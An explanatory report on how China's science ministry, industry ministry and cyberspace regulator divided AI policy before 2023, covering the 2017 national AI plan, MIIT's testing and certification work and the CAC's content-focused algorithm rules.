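# How China's science ministry, cyberspace regulator and industry ministry divided AI policy before 2023

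## The three bodies and where their authority came from

Three central government bodies made most of China's policy on artificial intelligence between 2017 and 2022. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) planned and funded research and led on ethics. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) promoted AI in manufacturing, telecoms and software, and its institutes tested and certified products. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) wrote binding rules for the algorithms behind online services. Each body extended its existing work to AI, using the money, staff and legal powers it had acquired for that work.

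By the end of 2022 China had some of the world's first binding national rules on AI. They covered recommendation algorithms, which choose what users see in a feed, and synthetic media such as deepfakes. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, Sheehan argued that both sets of rules grew out of official worry about the control of information online. Neither set addressed frontier-model risk, the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable general AI models, including serious misuse and loss of human control. Perhaps the bodies with power over AI were focused on other problems. Or perhaps the leadership's priorities, or the state of the technology, would have led to the same rules however authority was divided. Judging between these explanations requires knowing which central government bodies had authority over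 AI and which problems each was looking for.

### Ministries and Party commissions

China has two parallel hierarchies. On the state side, the National People's Congress passes laws, and the State Council, roughly a cabinet, directs the ministries. On the Communist Party side, the Central Committee works through departments and commissions. The Party has the final word, through direct reporting lines or Party committees inside state bodies. Sheehan's 2026 guide to the offices involved, *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, attributes almost all of China's AI regulations to the ministries and agencies on the bottom row of its chart. The bodies above them matter for direction and approval but are not usually involved in the detail.

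The science and industry ministries belong to the State Council, while the cyberspace regulator belongs to the Party but also acts under a state name.

### The science ministry

The science ministry exerts influence mainly through funding. The Ministry of Science and Technology's published accounts for 2020, *科学技术部 2020年度部门决算* (2021), show that it spent about 54.1 billion yuan that year, 98 percent of it on projects. Staff and running costs across its 24 budget units came to about 0.7 billion yuan. The total is a poor measure of the ministry's own size because it includes funds for national research programmes, which the ministry distributes across the country. The ministry itself had 17 internal departments.

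The science ministry decides the shape of the programmes: the plans for basic research, the major national projects, the national laboratories and the schemes to attract foreign experts. Its officials do not choose every project, because specialist agencies take the applications, review them and supervise the work. The National Natural Science Foundation, which the ministry oversees, runs its own grants with some independence.

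The accounts also contain the ministry's official list of duties, which includes research integrity but not ethics or AI, although the ministry was by then leading on both. A ministry's remit in this system can evidently grow through practice without appearing in the formal description. No entry on the list covers licensing commercial products or policing what companies put online. Companies that trained models with their own money had much less reason to listen to the science ministry than laboratories that depended on state grants, which had good reason to do so.

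One of the science ministry's duties overlapped with those of the industry ministry. The science ministry planned the development of high technology and its growth into industries, a duty that moved to the industry ministry in the reorganisation of March 2023, according to People's Daily's *重新组建科学技术部* (2023).

### The industry ministry

The industry ministry is a much broader organisation. It formally began work on 29 June 2008. In *工業・情報化部の発足*, a Japanese account of the launch, Tanaka (2008) called it the centrepiece of that year's government reorganisation. According to the US-China Business Council's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT)* (2020), it regulated telecoms and software, managed the electronics and computer industries, was responsible for broadcasting and satellite transmission networks, and oversaw the defence industry.

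Its ordinary work is organising industries by drawing up plans, picking model firms, recognising laboratories and promoting standards. China Electronics News' *2020，产业科技创新能力迈上新台阶* (2021) reviews a year of this work at the ministry's science and technology department. In 2020 the department named 63 companies as national examples of technological innovation, recognised 24 new key laboratories and set up 52 projects for industry's shared technical base. During the pandemic, it also got companies and local AI pilot zones to rush out software that helps doctors read CT scans, systems that take temperatures automatically, and robots. Officials with this job deal with AI as a range of products, so they naturally ask whether the products work and whether Chinese firms can make them.

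Much of the industry ministry's technical knowledge is in its subordinate institutes. The most important for AI is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank and testing body. Sheehan counts it among the most influential organizations in Chinese AI governance. Its staff worked closely with the cyberspace regulator, so the industry ministry's people contributed to rules that the regulator issued.

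The cyberspace regulator grew partly by taking over some of the industry ministry's work. The CCP Central Committee's *Plan for Deepening the Reform of Party and State Agencies* (2018) moved a national centre for network and information security from the ministry to the regulator's Party office. The ministry kept responsibility for building telecoms and internet networks, for its provincial communications offices and for supporting the centre's infrastructure.

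### The cyberspace regulator

In May 2011 the State Council's General Office set up a State Internet Information Office within the State Council Information Office, the government name for the Party's External Propaganda Office. The new office was to unify many agencies' efforts to clean up the internet, manage online news and other content, and punish websites that broke the rules. *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), from DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, traces the office's later history.

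Smith and Logan wrote for Australia's Lowy Institute in 2018 that more than 20 agencies, including the State Tobacco Monopoly Bureau, had taken some part in running the internet in China since the country connected to it in 1994. Party leaders also had reasons to unify this work quickly. *Information control 2.0*, Alsabah's 2016 study for the German institute MERICS, points to the Arab Spring and to the anger on Chinese social media after a train crash at Wenzhou in 2011.

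By February 2014 the Party had a leading group on cybersecurity and informatisation (the spread of digital technology through economy and government), chaired by Xi Jinping. The internet office merged with the group's general office. In August the State Council gave the reorganised office its state powers in a one-sentence notice, *Notice Concerning Empowering the Cyberspace Administration of China to Be Responsible* (2014), which put it in charge of managing internet content nationwide and enforcing the rules on it. Xinhua's *New office to regulate Internet content in China* (2014) linked the notice to false reports and libel on social media. The office then took the English name Cyberspace Administration of China but kept its Chinese name.

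In March 2018 the Central Committee turned the leading group into a standing commission. In a companion notice on its own structure, the State Council described the regulator as a single institution with two nameplates and placed it among the bodies directly under the Central Committee. "Two nameplates" is a technical term which, as far as outsiders can tell, means that one organisation has two official names. It serves the Party commission as the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, and it issues rules, fines companies and meets foreign governments as the Cyberspace Administration of China. Zhuang Rongwen, its director from 2018, was also a deputy head of the Party's Central Propaganda Department, and the regulator's website listed that post first.

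Three laws carried its powers beyond content:

- Under the 2016 Cybersecurity Law, the regulator coordinates cybersecurity work across agencies, including security reviews and the certification of critical network equipment.
- Under the 2021 Data Security Law, it coordinates the security of online data and, with State Council departments, controls the export of important data.
- Under the 2021 Personal Information Protection Law, it plans, coordinates and supervises the protection of personal data.

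Coordinating other agencies is a weaker power than making rules alone. DigiChina judged that the regulator had clear power to make rules directly only for online content and cross-border data. This is one reason to expect it to approach AI as a question of content, where its authority was clearest.

The argument has limits, because the cyberspace regulator has sometimes acted first and written the rule afterwards. On 2 July 2021, two days after the ride-hailing company DiDi raised 4.4 billion dollars in New York, the regulator opened its first cybersecurity review and stopped the company from registering new users. Existing law had not required DiDi to get Chinese government approval for the share sale. On 10 July the regulator published draft rules that would require a review before certain foreign listings. A year later it fined DiDi 1.2 billion dollars and withheld the full decision on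 national security grounds. The regulator was therefore not strictly limited by its statutes, so if its officials gave little thought to the dangers of very capable models, a lack of legal authority can be only part of the reason.

Chinese agencies typically publish a statement of their main duties, structure and staffing, which officials call the "three determinations", but the cyberspace regulator has not. It also publishes no budget, and by August 2022 there was no public report of any meeting of the commission it serves. It is unclear whether a citizen can sue the regulator. A court in Harbin held in 2019 that the city's cyberspace office was not an administrative organ and so could not be a defendant, but Shanghai's office appeared as a defendant in 2020 and seems not to have objected.

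Alsabah reviewed job advertisements and media reports and found that the cyberspace regulator mainly wanted recruits with at least two years of propaganda work, and that several of its nine known offices had names that suggested such work. This evidence is thin, because an office's name doesn't establish what its staff do, but it fits what is known about the regulator's origins.

The cyberspace regulator was also slow to become powerful. In 2016, by the same account, it lacked the staff and capacity to compete with the industry ministry, and its work on AI consisted mostly of posting reports on its website. According to Smith and Logan, it struggled against better-resourced agencies until its 2018 upgrade brought it more money, staff and functions. So when the State Council issued its national AI plan in July 2017, the regulator had only a minor role in AI, and it was not inevitable that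 it would later lead on AI rules.

Two other bodies had smaller roles in AI policy before 2023. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, was involved mainly through projects to build computing infrastructure. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, handled cybercrime and the law-enforcement side of regulation.

### From draft to rule

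Chinese agencies have many overlapping responsibilities. Tanaka reported that when the State Council approved the duties of the reorganised ministries in June 2008, it decided that one department should be responsible for each matter, and that where a matter needed several departments, one of them should lead. The AI rules followed this pattern, with the cyberspace regulator in the lead.

In Sheehan's account, the process behind these rules starts when a new technology or a public scandal creates a problem, and scholars, journalists and companies argue about what to do. The regulator brings the issue to the highest decision-making bodies, such as the Central Committee. Once the Central Committee approves it as a subject for regulation, the regulator writes a draft, often with help from experts at think tanks under the industry ministry or the science ministry. It then publishes the draft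 for comment, usually for 30 days but sometimes for fewer. Other agencies co-sign the final text, which commits them to the rule and adds their enforcement powers to the regulator's.

The stage when drafts circulate among the ministries is the hardest to see. When the cyberspace regulator published draft data regulations in November 2021, it said it had worked with "relevant departments" but did not name them. Unlike many State Council agencies, it also doesn't publish an annual agenda of planned rules.

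Xi's part seems to have been small. He set a direction in a 2018 speech calling for AI that is safe, reliable and controllable. But state media, which often credit him with personal command of a policy, have not done so for the AI rules. Sheehan also sees the texts as lacking the uncompromising style that usually marks Xi's interventions. If this is right, the agencies had room to bring in their own concerns, and it mattered more which of them drafted the rules than if Xi had dictated the policy.

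Much of the drafting process is hidden, so the list of signatories is some of the best evidence of who shaped a rule. The lead drafter signs first, and a high place after it suggests influence. From mid-2023, for example, the NDRC appeared second on key AI regulations, which Sheehan links to an unannounced coordinating role that the leadership gave it. A missing name can be just as informative. The science ministry, for instance, signed neither the rules on recommendation algorithms nor those on synthetic media. But signatures are only a rough measure of who contributed what, since CAICT's experts could shape a text months before the industry ministry signed it.

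Signatures also count for more on some documents than on others, since the documents themselves differ in force.

| Kind of document | Who issues it | Force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | The national legislature | Binding | Cybersecurity Law, 2016 |
| Plan | The State Council or a ministry | Sets goals and tasks for officials | National AI plan, 2017 |
| Principles and norms | Expert committees | Advisory | AI governance principles, 2019 |
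| Opinions, guiding opinions, notices | Agencies, alone or jointly; sometimes the Party's Central Committee | Not legally enforceable when they come from an administrative agency | Guiding opinions on algorithms, September 2021 |
| Provisions and measures | Agencies, alone or jointly | Binding on companies | Provisions on recommendation algorithms, December 2021 |
| Standards | Standards committees | Technical detail, with most force where a binding rule relies on it | Cybersecurity standards from the national committee TC260 |

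The legal status of the provisions issued by the cyberspace regulator (CAC) is unclear. Under Chinese law, binding "departmental rules" come from agencies of the State Council, and the CAC is formally not one. The Personal Information Protection Law uses "CAC provisions" where the usual phrase is "departmental rules", which DigiChina takes as a hint that the regulator's rules may be something else. Still, the CAC has issued them as departmental rules since 2017, and companies have had to comply.

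A company cannot lose a court case over a guiding opinion, but officials use these documents to settle what the binding rules of the next few years will cover and which agency will write them.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", and translators have to choose from context. English-speaking AI researchers mostly use "AI safety" for accidents, misuse and loss of control. In a Chinese policy document, *anquan* may mean the same thing, or it may mean protection against hackers or protection of the political order. Alsabah noted in 2016 that Chinese decision-makers understood cybersecurity above all as heading off threats to political stability that begin online. For most of the time the cyberspace regulator has dealt with AI, its main concern has been what its officials call "content security", which means keeping illegal or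 politically unwanted material out of what services publish, recommend or generate.

The rules on recommendation algorithms require providers to complete a self-assessment report if their algorithms can sway public opinion or mobilise people, regardless of how capable the systems are. The report's title can be translated as "algorithm safety self-assessment", which to an English reader sounds like a check on whether a system might get out of control.

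Xi used the word *anquan* in his 2018 speech, and in 2019 an expert committee attached to the science ministry included "*anquan* and controllable" among its eight principles for AI. That phrase covers control over the technology itself, so reading every use of *anquan* as censorship would also be a mistake. The word's meaning has since broadened. In 2025 two bodies under the cyberspace regulator, the standards committee TC260 and the cybersecurity centre CNCERT, published a framework on AI *anquan* that, as Sheehan notes, pays close attention to extreme risks such as loss of human control. Officials before 2023 therefore already had a term broad enough to cover frontier-model risk, but whether they meant it that way in a given document depends on the harms listed there.

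## The 2017 national AI plan and the science ministry's lead

On 20 July 2017 the State Council published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which set goals for AI research, industry and law up to 2030. Its best-known goal was to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by that year. The plan covers subjects ranging from brain-inspired chips to smart fisheries, but the science ministry is the only ministry named in the Chinese text.

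Li Meng, a vice-minister of science and technology, described the plan's origins at a press briefing the next day (State Council Information Office 2017). Engineers from the national academies, including Xu Kuangdi, had proposed a major state AI programme in July 2016, and the leadership quickly agreed. The science ministry, the economic planners at the NDRC and the Chinese Academy of Engineering then drafted the plan with several hundred experts, and the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's highest decision-making group, approved it. In The Diplomat's *China's AI Agenda Advances*, the defence analyst Elsa Kania suggests that the plan was also influenced by the defeat of the Go champion Lee Sedol by Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program in March 2016, which some called China's "Sputnik moment", and by a 2015 proposal from Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, for a state-funded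 "China Brain" programme.

### The organisation chapter

The plan's final chapter, in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), sets out who was to do the work. At the top was a leading small group on reform of the science and technology system, a committee of senior officials that coordinates ministries. It was to plan the whole effort, decide on major tasks and policies, and supervise the departments that carried them out. Below it, the science ministry was to run the main research programme with other departments, and a new office inside the ministry was to advance the whole plan. An AI Strategy Advisory Committee was to study long-range questions and advise on major decisions.

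The plan also gave the leading group on science reform the job of promoting AI laws and regulations. Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, contrasted this group with a sometimes competing one, the group on cybersecurity and informatisation, which sat above the cyberspace regulator. Although the plan assigned AI law to the science side of government, the cyberspace regulator led on the binding rules of 2021 and 2022, so that part of the later division of labour did not come from the plan.

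The research programme was called "1+N". The "1" was a new AI megaproject, a large research programme under central direction. It would fund basic theory and technologies that many industries could share. The "N" stood for existing and forthcoming programmes in fields such as chips, basic software, brain science, quantum computing and robotics. The government had already announced 15 megaprojects for the period to 2030, and AI became the sixteenth. Li told reporters that the state would take on the core, long-range work and leave the rest to companies, with local governments and private investors sharing the cost.

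### The launch in November 2017

The science ministry held a meeting on 15 November 2017 to start the work. It announced the members of the advisory committee and introduced the implementation office, which brought together 15 bodies, including the ministry itself. *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) instead lists the ministry and 15 other agencies, and dates the office to September. The extra agency is probably a slip, because Murphy's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*, which drew on Chinese government and media reports, gives 15 as the total, and Kania also counts the ministry among the 15.

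Three of the fifteen had military functions:

- the office of the Central Military-Civil Fusion Development Commission, a Party body that promotes the sharing of technology between civilian and military users;
- the Science and Technology Commission of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces;
- the Equipment Development Department of the same commission.

Their presence matched the plan's chapter on military use, which covers command decisions, war-gaming and equipment. Kania also mentions the NDRC and the industry ministry as members, but not the cyberspace regulator. She describes the NDRC, the industry ministry and the science ministry as the three lead bodies.

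The advisory committee had 27 members. Its head was Pan Yunhe, a computer-aided design specialist from the Chinese Academy of Engineering, whose earlier research on AI strategy had contributed to the plan. Sixteen others were also academicians, five came from research institutes and universities, and five came from companies: Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, the voice-recognition firm iFlytek and the chip designer Horizon Robotics.

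A table in Triolo and Goodrich's essay gives each member's speciality. Most worked in computing, automation or electronics. The others included an immunologist and an expert on smart agriculture. Li Bin, from a government centre for testing information security, covered cybersecurity, and Xue Lan, a professor at Tsinghua University, covered innovation and the globalisation of technology. The table lists nobody under law, ethics or the safety of AI systems.

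The full committee doesn't seem to have met often. Apart from the launch, Murphy found Chinese media reports of only one event that all its members attended, a work conference of the implementation office in February 2019. Members may well have given advice individually, which would leave little public trace. One member, Min Wanli of Alibaba, told a Chinese newspaper that the committee's job was to give the government strategic guidance on AI, particularly on developing the industry. The science ministry later created a separate expert committee on governance.

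The ministry also named four companies to build national "open innovation platforms", shared technical services on which other firms could develop products. According to USITO's *China Launches Implementation of National AI Development Plan*, Baidu would work on self-driving vehicles, Alibaba on smart cities, Tencent on medical imaging and iFlytek on voice technology. None of the platforms was for general-purpose models, which did not yet exist as a commercial product.

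### Why the science ministry led

The science ministry had overseen the 863 programme for applied research and the 973 programme for basic research (the numbers stand for March 1986 and March 1997), and both had produced some of the technology behind AI. According to Triolo and Goodrich, it also controlled most of the central government's research funding. The plan's drafters worried most about China's weakness in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, which made the plan a natural fit for the ministry that paid for research.

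Several observers also thought the science ministry was acting in its own interest. Triolo and Webster, who wrote the political part of the brief by Creemers and colleagues, thought the plan was clearly driven by a "waning" ministry that wanted to stay relevant. Laskai, in *Beijing's AI Strategy*, a 2017 post for the Council on Foreign Relations, read it as an attempt to take back control of high technology from other ministries and from experts at the academies. Some evidence supports this view. The government had already issued an AI plan in May 2016, which CSET's *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan* describes as one of the country's earliest national strategies for the AI industry. Triolo and Goodrich list the NDRC as its issuer, and a year later the lead had moved to the science ministry.

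Laskai's point about the academies is less convincing. Academicians proposed the plan, their academy helped write it, and one of them chaired the advisory committee. The NDRC also co-wrote the plan. The science ministry gained from the plan, but it did not give itself the lead single-handedly.

### Where the lead was nominal

Triolo and Goodrich say the science ministry had only the "nominal lead". It was a small ministry with few subordinate organisations or state-owned companies. The NDRC and the Ministry of Finance handled long-range planning and the overall level of investment in high technology. The NDRC could also give grants to AI companies quickly and at its own discretion, and it had a say over foreign investment. In October 2017, a month before the science ministry's launch meeting, the NDRC announced its own AI megaproject, with money for chips, cloud services and open-source platforms.

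The industry ministry was responsible for the industries themselves, including parts of the semiconductor sector. It issued its own three-year action plan for AI in December 2017, and its institutes played a leading role in a new industry alliance.

Private companies also limited the science ministry's lead. Baidu had opened a deep learning institute in 2013, four years before the plan. Triolo and Webster doubted that science officials could lead AI development in practice when private firms had the data and could pay for the best researchers. Triolo and Goodrich noted that earlier national drives on the "internet of things" in 2008 and big data in 2013 appeared to have faded, and wondered whether the AI drive would too.

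Their essay, published on 28 February 2018, also predicted that the cyberspace regulator would have less influence over industrial development than the "big three" of the science ministry, the NDRC and the industry ministry. They expected the regulator to concentrate on law, regulation and standards for AI and big data, as well as handling cybersecurity, privacy and transfers of data abroad. They gave self-driving cars as their example of where the data questions would arise.

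The forecast was right about the regulator's function but less accurate about the subject of its rules. The regulator's first major AI rules dealt with recommendation feeds, and the essay does not mention online content among its AI concerns. But weeks before the Party strengthened the regulator in March 2018, two outside analysts could predict much of the division of labour from what each body already did. This is further evidence that the division grew out of the bodies' existing responsibilities.

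The science ministry continued to lead on AI development. In July 2022 it issued guidance on finding new uses for AI across the economy, jointly with the ministries of education, industry, transport and agriculture and the National Health Commission, according to CSET's *Guiding Opinions on Accelerating Scenario Innovation to Promote the High-Quality Development*. The cyberspace regulator was not among the issuers. The science ministry has since lost this role to the NDRC, which now leads on spreading AI through the economy under the "AI+" plan. Sheehan explains that after the 2023 reorganisation, the science ministry became the office of a new Party commission on science and technology. The ministry's staff now compare it to the White House's science policy office.

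### Targets for industry and for law

The State Council set goals for three dates.

| Date | Technology | Core AI industry | Law, ethics and security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Level with the world's most advanced | Over 150 billion yuan | First ethical norms, policies and regulations, in some areas |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in theory; some technologies world-leading | Over 400 billion yuan | First system of laws, ethical norms and policies; ability to assess and control AI security |
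| 2030 | World-leading overall | Over 1 trillion yuan | More complete laws, ethical norms and policies |

The plan's industrial goals were numerical, and they were steep given that Laskai put the value of China's AI industry in 2017 at around 10 billion yuan. The legal goals had no numbers and didn't list the laws China would need, so no one could prove that an official had missed them. The plan includes security assessment only at the 2025 stage.

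The plan gives its detail on law in a chapter of "guarantee measures", which are meant to support its main aims. They include tax breaks, technical standards, job training and AI lessons in schools. The measure on law is about rules and ethical norms that "promote the development of AI", and covers civil and criminal liability, privacy, property, and ways of tracing who is responsible when something goes wrong. The drafters wanted safety rules for self-driving vehicles and service robots first, because those products were closest to use and clear rules would help them spread quickly. Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the permissive years from 2017 to early 2020 the "Go-Go Era".

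A separate measure deals with the supervision of AI *anquan* (safety or security). It calls for two layers of supervision, one holding designers accountable and the other overseeing how people use the product, to cover the whole process from the design of an algorithm to its use. The government would build a platform for testing AI across different fields, promote security certification, and punish the abuse of data, invasions of privacy and unethical conduct. Triolo and Webster called the plan's attention to regulation and ethics "uncommonly foresighted".

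Under the same measure, officials were to focus on employment in the near term and social ethics in the long term. Officials kept to these themes in public. At the briefing in July, a reporter mentioned the dispute over a Baidu driverless car on Beijing's Fifth Ring Road and asked how the government would handle the problems AI brought. Li replied that the effects of AI were controllable overall, and spent most of his answer on jobs. He said that machines had put workshop craftsmen out of work too, but that in the long run technology created far more jobs than it destroyed. At the November launch, the ministry's leaders listed the risks as employment, ethics and privacy.

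The plan's opening chapter also lists social stability among the things AI could affect, and presents AI as a tool for protecting it, partly by detecting changes in what groups of people think and feel. This concern came before the division of remits that might have steered attention toward stability. It was already present in 2017, in a plan from the science side of government, when the cyberspace regulator had little to do with AI. The guarantee measures, however, contain nothing on online content such as recommendation feeds, fake video or what AI might publish, so the plan does not explain why those subjects were prominent a few years later.

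### Passages that could have covered severe risk

Some of the plan's language was broad enough to support work on much more serious dangers. The plan called for a system to monitor AI security and give early warning, continuous forecasting of the technology's direction, and ways of handling emergencies in complex situations. Evaluations of AI systems were to consider complexity, risk, uncertainty and whether people could interpret what a system was doing. The plan also called for AI to stay "safe, reliable and controllable", the phrase Xi used in 2018. The Chinese text includes a clause on responding to risks and challenges with foresight that is missing from the English translation.

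The most striking phrase is "robot alienation" (机器人异化). In Marxist writing, which every Chinese official studies, alienation happens when something people have made gains power over them. Applied to robots, it could plausibly mean machines escaping human control. But the plan does not define it, and the phrase appears in a sentence about international cooperation, as a shared problem for countries to study. Creemers warned that some phrases in the plan were meant to soothe officials in a bureaucracy that works by consensus rather than to affect policy, and a single undefined phrase could easily be one of them.

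The plan's drafters hoped for systems combining people and machines whose learning and thinking would approach or exceed the human level. One of the research topics in the Chinese text is the mathematics of "general AI" (通用人工智能), now the standard Chinese term for artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The English version has "common AI", which hides the connection. The Jamestown Foundation (2025) treats the plan as the start of a steady official effort toward AGI. A few entries in a long list of research topics are weak evidence for that reading, but they do show that the drafters were familiar with the idea.

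The plan did not make any agency responsible for acting on its passages about risk, including the security measure and the sentence on robot alienation. The leading group on science reform was responsible for AI law in general, and the office in the science ministry was responsible for the plan in general. The State Council left more specific assignments for later, with an instruction to break the plan into tasks and decide which units were responsible for each.

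A partial exception was the megaproject that the science ministry was to run, which included forecasting AI's development and studying its effects on the economy and society. The ministry could therefore have paid for research on severe risks under its own programme, but it would have needed another agency to act on the findings.

Li's briefing offers a simpler reason why nobody filled the gap. He divided AI into weak, strong and super-intelligent stages, and said that experts around the world generally did not expect strong AI, which would come very close to human intelligence, until about 2050. It would first need breakthroughs in brain science. The new generation of AI in the plan's title was more modest and relied on big data. Officials who believed this had little reason in 2017 to make any ministry responsible for the dangers of human-level machines.

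## The industry ministry's action plan, testing and certification

On 12 December 2017, five months after the State Council published the national AI plan, the industry ministry issued its Three-Year Action Plan for Promoting Development of a New Generation Artificial Intelligence Industry, covering 2018 to 2020. The ministry picked eight kinds of product and set targets for each. The table gives a selection from DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) of the plan.

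| Product | Targets for 2020 |
|---|---|
| Connected vehicles | A reliable and secure computing platform that supports highly autonomous driving |
| Service robots | Mass production for homes and public services; demonstrations of over 20 applications |
| Drones | Stabilisers precise to 0.005 degrees; automatic avoidance of controlled airspace |
| Medical imaging | Detection of over 95 percent of common diseases, with under 1 percent false negatives and under 5 percent false positives |
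| Video and image recognition | In complex moving scenes, over 97 percent of faces detected and over 90 percent correctly recognised |
| Voice interaction | 96 percent average accuracy for spoken Chinese; over 92 percent from five metres away |
| Translation | Over 85 percent accuracy between Chinese and English |
| Smart home | Smart televisions in over 90 percent of the market |

The ministry also set targets for components and factories. Chips for running neural networks in the cloud were to reach 128 trillion operations per second, and digital workshops were to cut operating costs and product development times by 20 percent. The ministry seems to have set some targets hastily. For example, a medical system that misses fewer than 1 percent of cases detects more than 99 percent, so the separate 95 percent detection target is redundant if the terms have their usual meanings. Still, officials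 could check whether most of these targets had been met, which they could not do for the national plan's goals for law and ethics.

CAICT, the ministry's think tank, presented the two plans as complementary. In *What we do to embrace the Intelligence New Norm*, CAICT slides from around early 2018, Wang described the national plan as focused on basic theory and key technologies, and the action plan on industry and applications. Lu Chuncong, a CAICT director, made much the same distinction in China Daily's *Key AI guidelines unveiled* (2017).

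The ministry also used industrial policy methods. It proposed subsidised insurance for major new equipment and encouraged government departments to adopt AI early, so that companies would have customers for unproven products. It named existing funds for upgrading manufacturing and the national science programmes as sources of funding, so its plan depended partly on research money that the science ministry distributed.

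Testing was a modest part of the industry ministry's action plan, which aimed to establish by 2020 a system of AI standards, a third-party testing platform and a service to evaluate the intelligence, reliability and safety of important products. The plan put these in a chapter on support for industry, alongside shared training data, patent services and faster networks. A separate clause dealt with security, mainly finding vulnerabilities and detecting attacks in products such as smart cars and smart homes. Testing was thus part of industrial policy from the start. It helps buyers compare products, as when a hospital needs to know which of two scanning systems is more accurate, and it helps manufacturers of good products by independently confirming their quality.

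### The institutes behind the testing

The ministry left most of this work to its institutes and to the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), a government-sponsored body founded on 13 October 2017. Cheng (2017) reported in *China calls for AI alliance* that more than 240 companies and institutes had joined by the inauguration, where a deputy head of the NDRC urged them to work together.

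*China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance* (Luong and Arnold, 2021), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, says that the alliance's founding institutions included CAICT and the China Electronics Standardization Institute. It says the NDRC, the science ministry, the industry ministry and the cyberspace regulator led the founding. So the alliance did not belong to the industry ministry alone, although CAICT led it in practice.

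The alliance called itself market-driven, and 511 of the 567 members on its list in March 2020 were companies. But state-owned companies and government bodies held nearly half of the 28 vice-chair positions, compared with 9 percent of ordinary memberships. Luong and Arnold therefore think it reasonable to assume that the alliance followed the central government's priorities when they differed from industry's.

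The alliance also helped the government choose which companies to support. iDeepWise, a company working on brain-inspired AI, won the alliance's 2018 competition in medical AI. The prize was 500,000 yuan in cash, 6 million yuan in research subsidies over three years and an investment of 20 million yuan from a state-backed fund. Such sums could decide whether a start-up survives, though they matter little to larger alliance members such as Baidu and Alibaba.

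According to Wang, the alliance held a workshop on testing AI chips ten days after its founding, and one on standards for smart speakers four days later. By the end of January 2018, it had also held workshops on speech services, computer vision and AI security products. Several of the workshops came before the action plan, so the ministry was partly endorsing work that its institutes had already started.

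The China Electronics Standardization Institute, which is also under the industry ministry, concentrated on standards. In 2018 it oversaw a white paper on AI standardisation by more than 30 academic and industry organisations. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) of excerpts from that paper includes a section on safety, ethics and privacy. That year the Standardization Administration of China also set up a national working group on AI standards, according to CSET (2021). Testers need shared standards because a score of 96 percent in speech recognition means very little until everyone agrees on the recordings, the background noise and what counts as an error.

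CAICT also tried to say what could go wrong with AI. Its AI Security White Paper, excerpts of which appeared in English in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), sorted the risks into six groups:

- cybersecurity, such as flaws and backdoors in the software used to build AI;
- data, such as biased or altered training data and leaks of private information;
- algorithms, such as design faults and decisions that nobody can explain;
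- information, meaning the effect of AI on what people publish and read;
- society, chiefly unemployment, with ethical problems and physical injury;
- the nation, meaning military security and the security of the political system.

The list is much broader than content security, but CAICT's definitions don't mention people losing control of a very capable system. The paper does open with Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and the Asilomar Principles, AI guidelines that Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk helped launch in 2017. CAICT also recommended making AI more consistent with human values, which sounds close to what researchers now call alignment, but it assigned this work to ethics research. It also proposed a public platform to test AI products for security defects and certify them.

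### The committee on online content

In early 2019 the cyberspace regulator asked the alliance to create a Cyberspace Technical Committee to investigate AI's role in online content. CAICT led the committee, with Zhejiang University and an information institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences as partners. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) reconstructs the committee's work largely from slides that the alliance put on its website in 2020.

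The regulator had good reason to consult another ministry's experts, because its own technical expertise in AI was limited. The alliance, which it already helped to supervise, could connect it with engineers and the large internet companies.

In its first year the committee worked on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and content security. It held seminars and workshops with academics, think tanks and the leading internet platforms.

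The committee drafted a pledge for companies to sign on recommendation algorithms, committing them to protect users' data, respect users' right to choose and spread "a positive and healthy online culture". It also wrote technical requirements for recommendation systems in news and finance. Political worry about news feeds led to product certification within about a year. By 2020, the alliance had turned this work into an official evaluation and certificate for "trustworthy" recommendation systems in news.

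The work on deepfakes was at an earlier stage. In January 2020 the committee asked companies to send descriptions of software that could create or detect them, along with any recommendations. It began drafting methods for evaluating detection tools and built a prototype system for managing fabricated video, though little is known about the prototype. The work on content security was about using AI to find illegal or harmful material rather than controlling AI itself.

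Triolo and Goodrich warned in 2018 that industry alliances in China had a mixed record, particularly in influencing policy. This committee seems to have done better than they expected. Sheehan describes its pledges, standards and certificates as a rough sketch of the rules on recommendation algorithms that the regulator issued in 2021. The users' right to choose, for example, reappears there as a right to switch recommendations off. He is more cautious about whether the committee's work caused those rules. It gave the regulator a chance to learn about the technology and try out ideas, but outsiders can't trace particular clauses to particular workshops.

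This episode is some of the better evidence that remits shaped what Chinese experts studied. CAICT's own white paper on AI security covered everything from software flaws to unemployment, but when the cyberspace regulator commissioned the institute, it worked on news feeds, fake videos and illegal content. The narrower focus reflected the regulator's responsibility for online content. However, CAICT's own list didn't include frontier-model risk either, so the commission can't have diverted it from work on that subject.

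### Trustworthy AI and the facial recognition certificates

CAICT's next programme, the "Trustworthy AI Evaluation", was less tied to content. CAICT launched it in April 2021 and invited Chinese companies to submit products. In July, CAICT and JD Explore Academy, a research lab of the e-commerce company JD, published China's first white paper on trustworthy AI.

CAICT and JD's *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021) treats stability, explainability and fairness as central concerns. Its preface quotes Xi's 2018 speech on AI and cites the AI principles that the G20 adopted in 2019. CAICT and JD wanted to turn such principles into engineering. In particular, they recommended wider use of federated learning, which trains a shared model without collecting everyone's data in one place, and differential privacy, which adds statistical noise so that outsiders can't easily recover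 facts about individuals. They also proposed more legislation and commercial insurance for AI.

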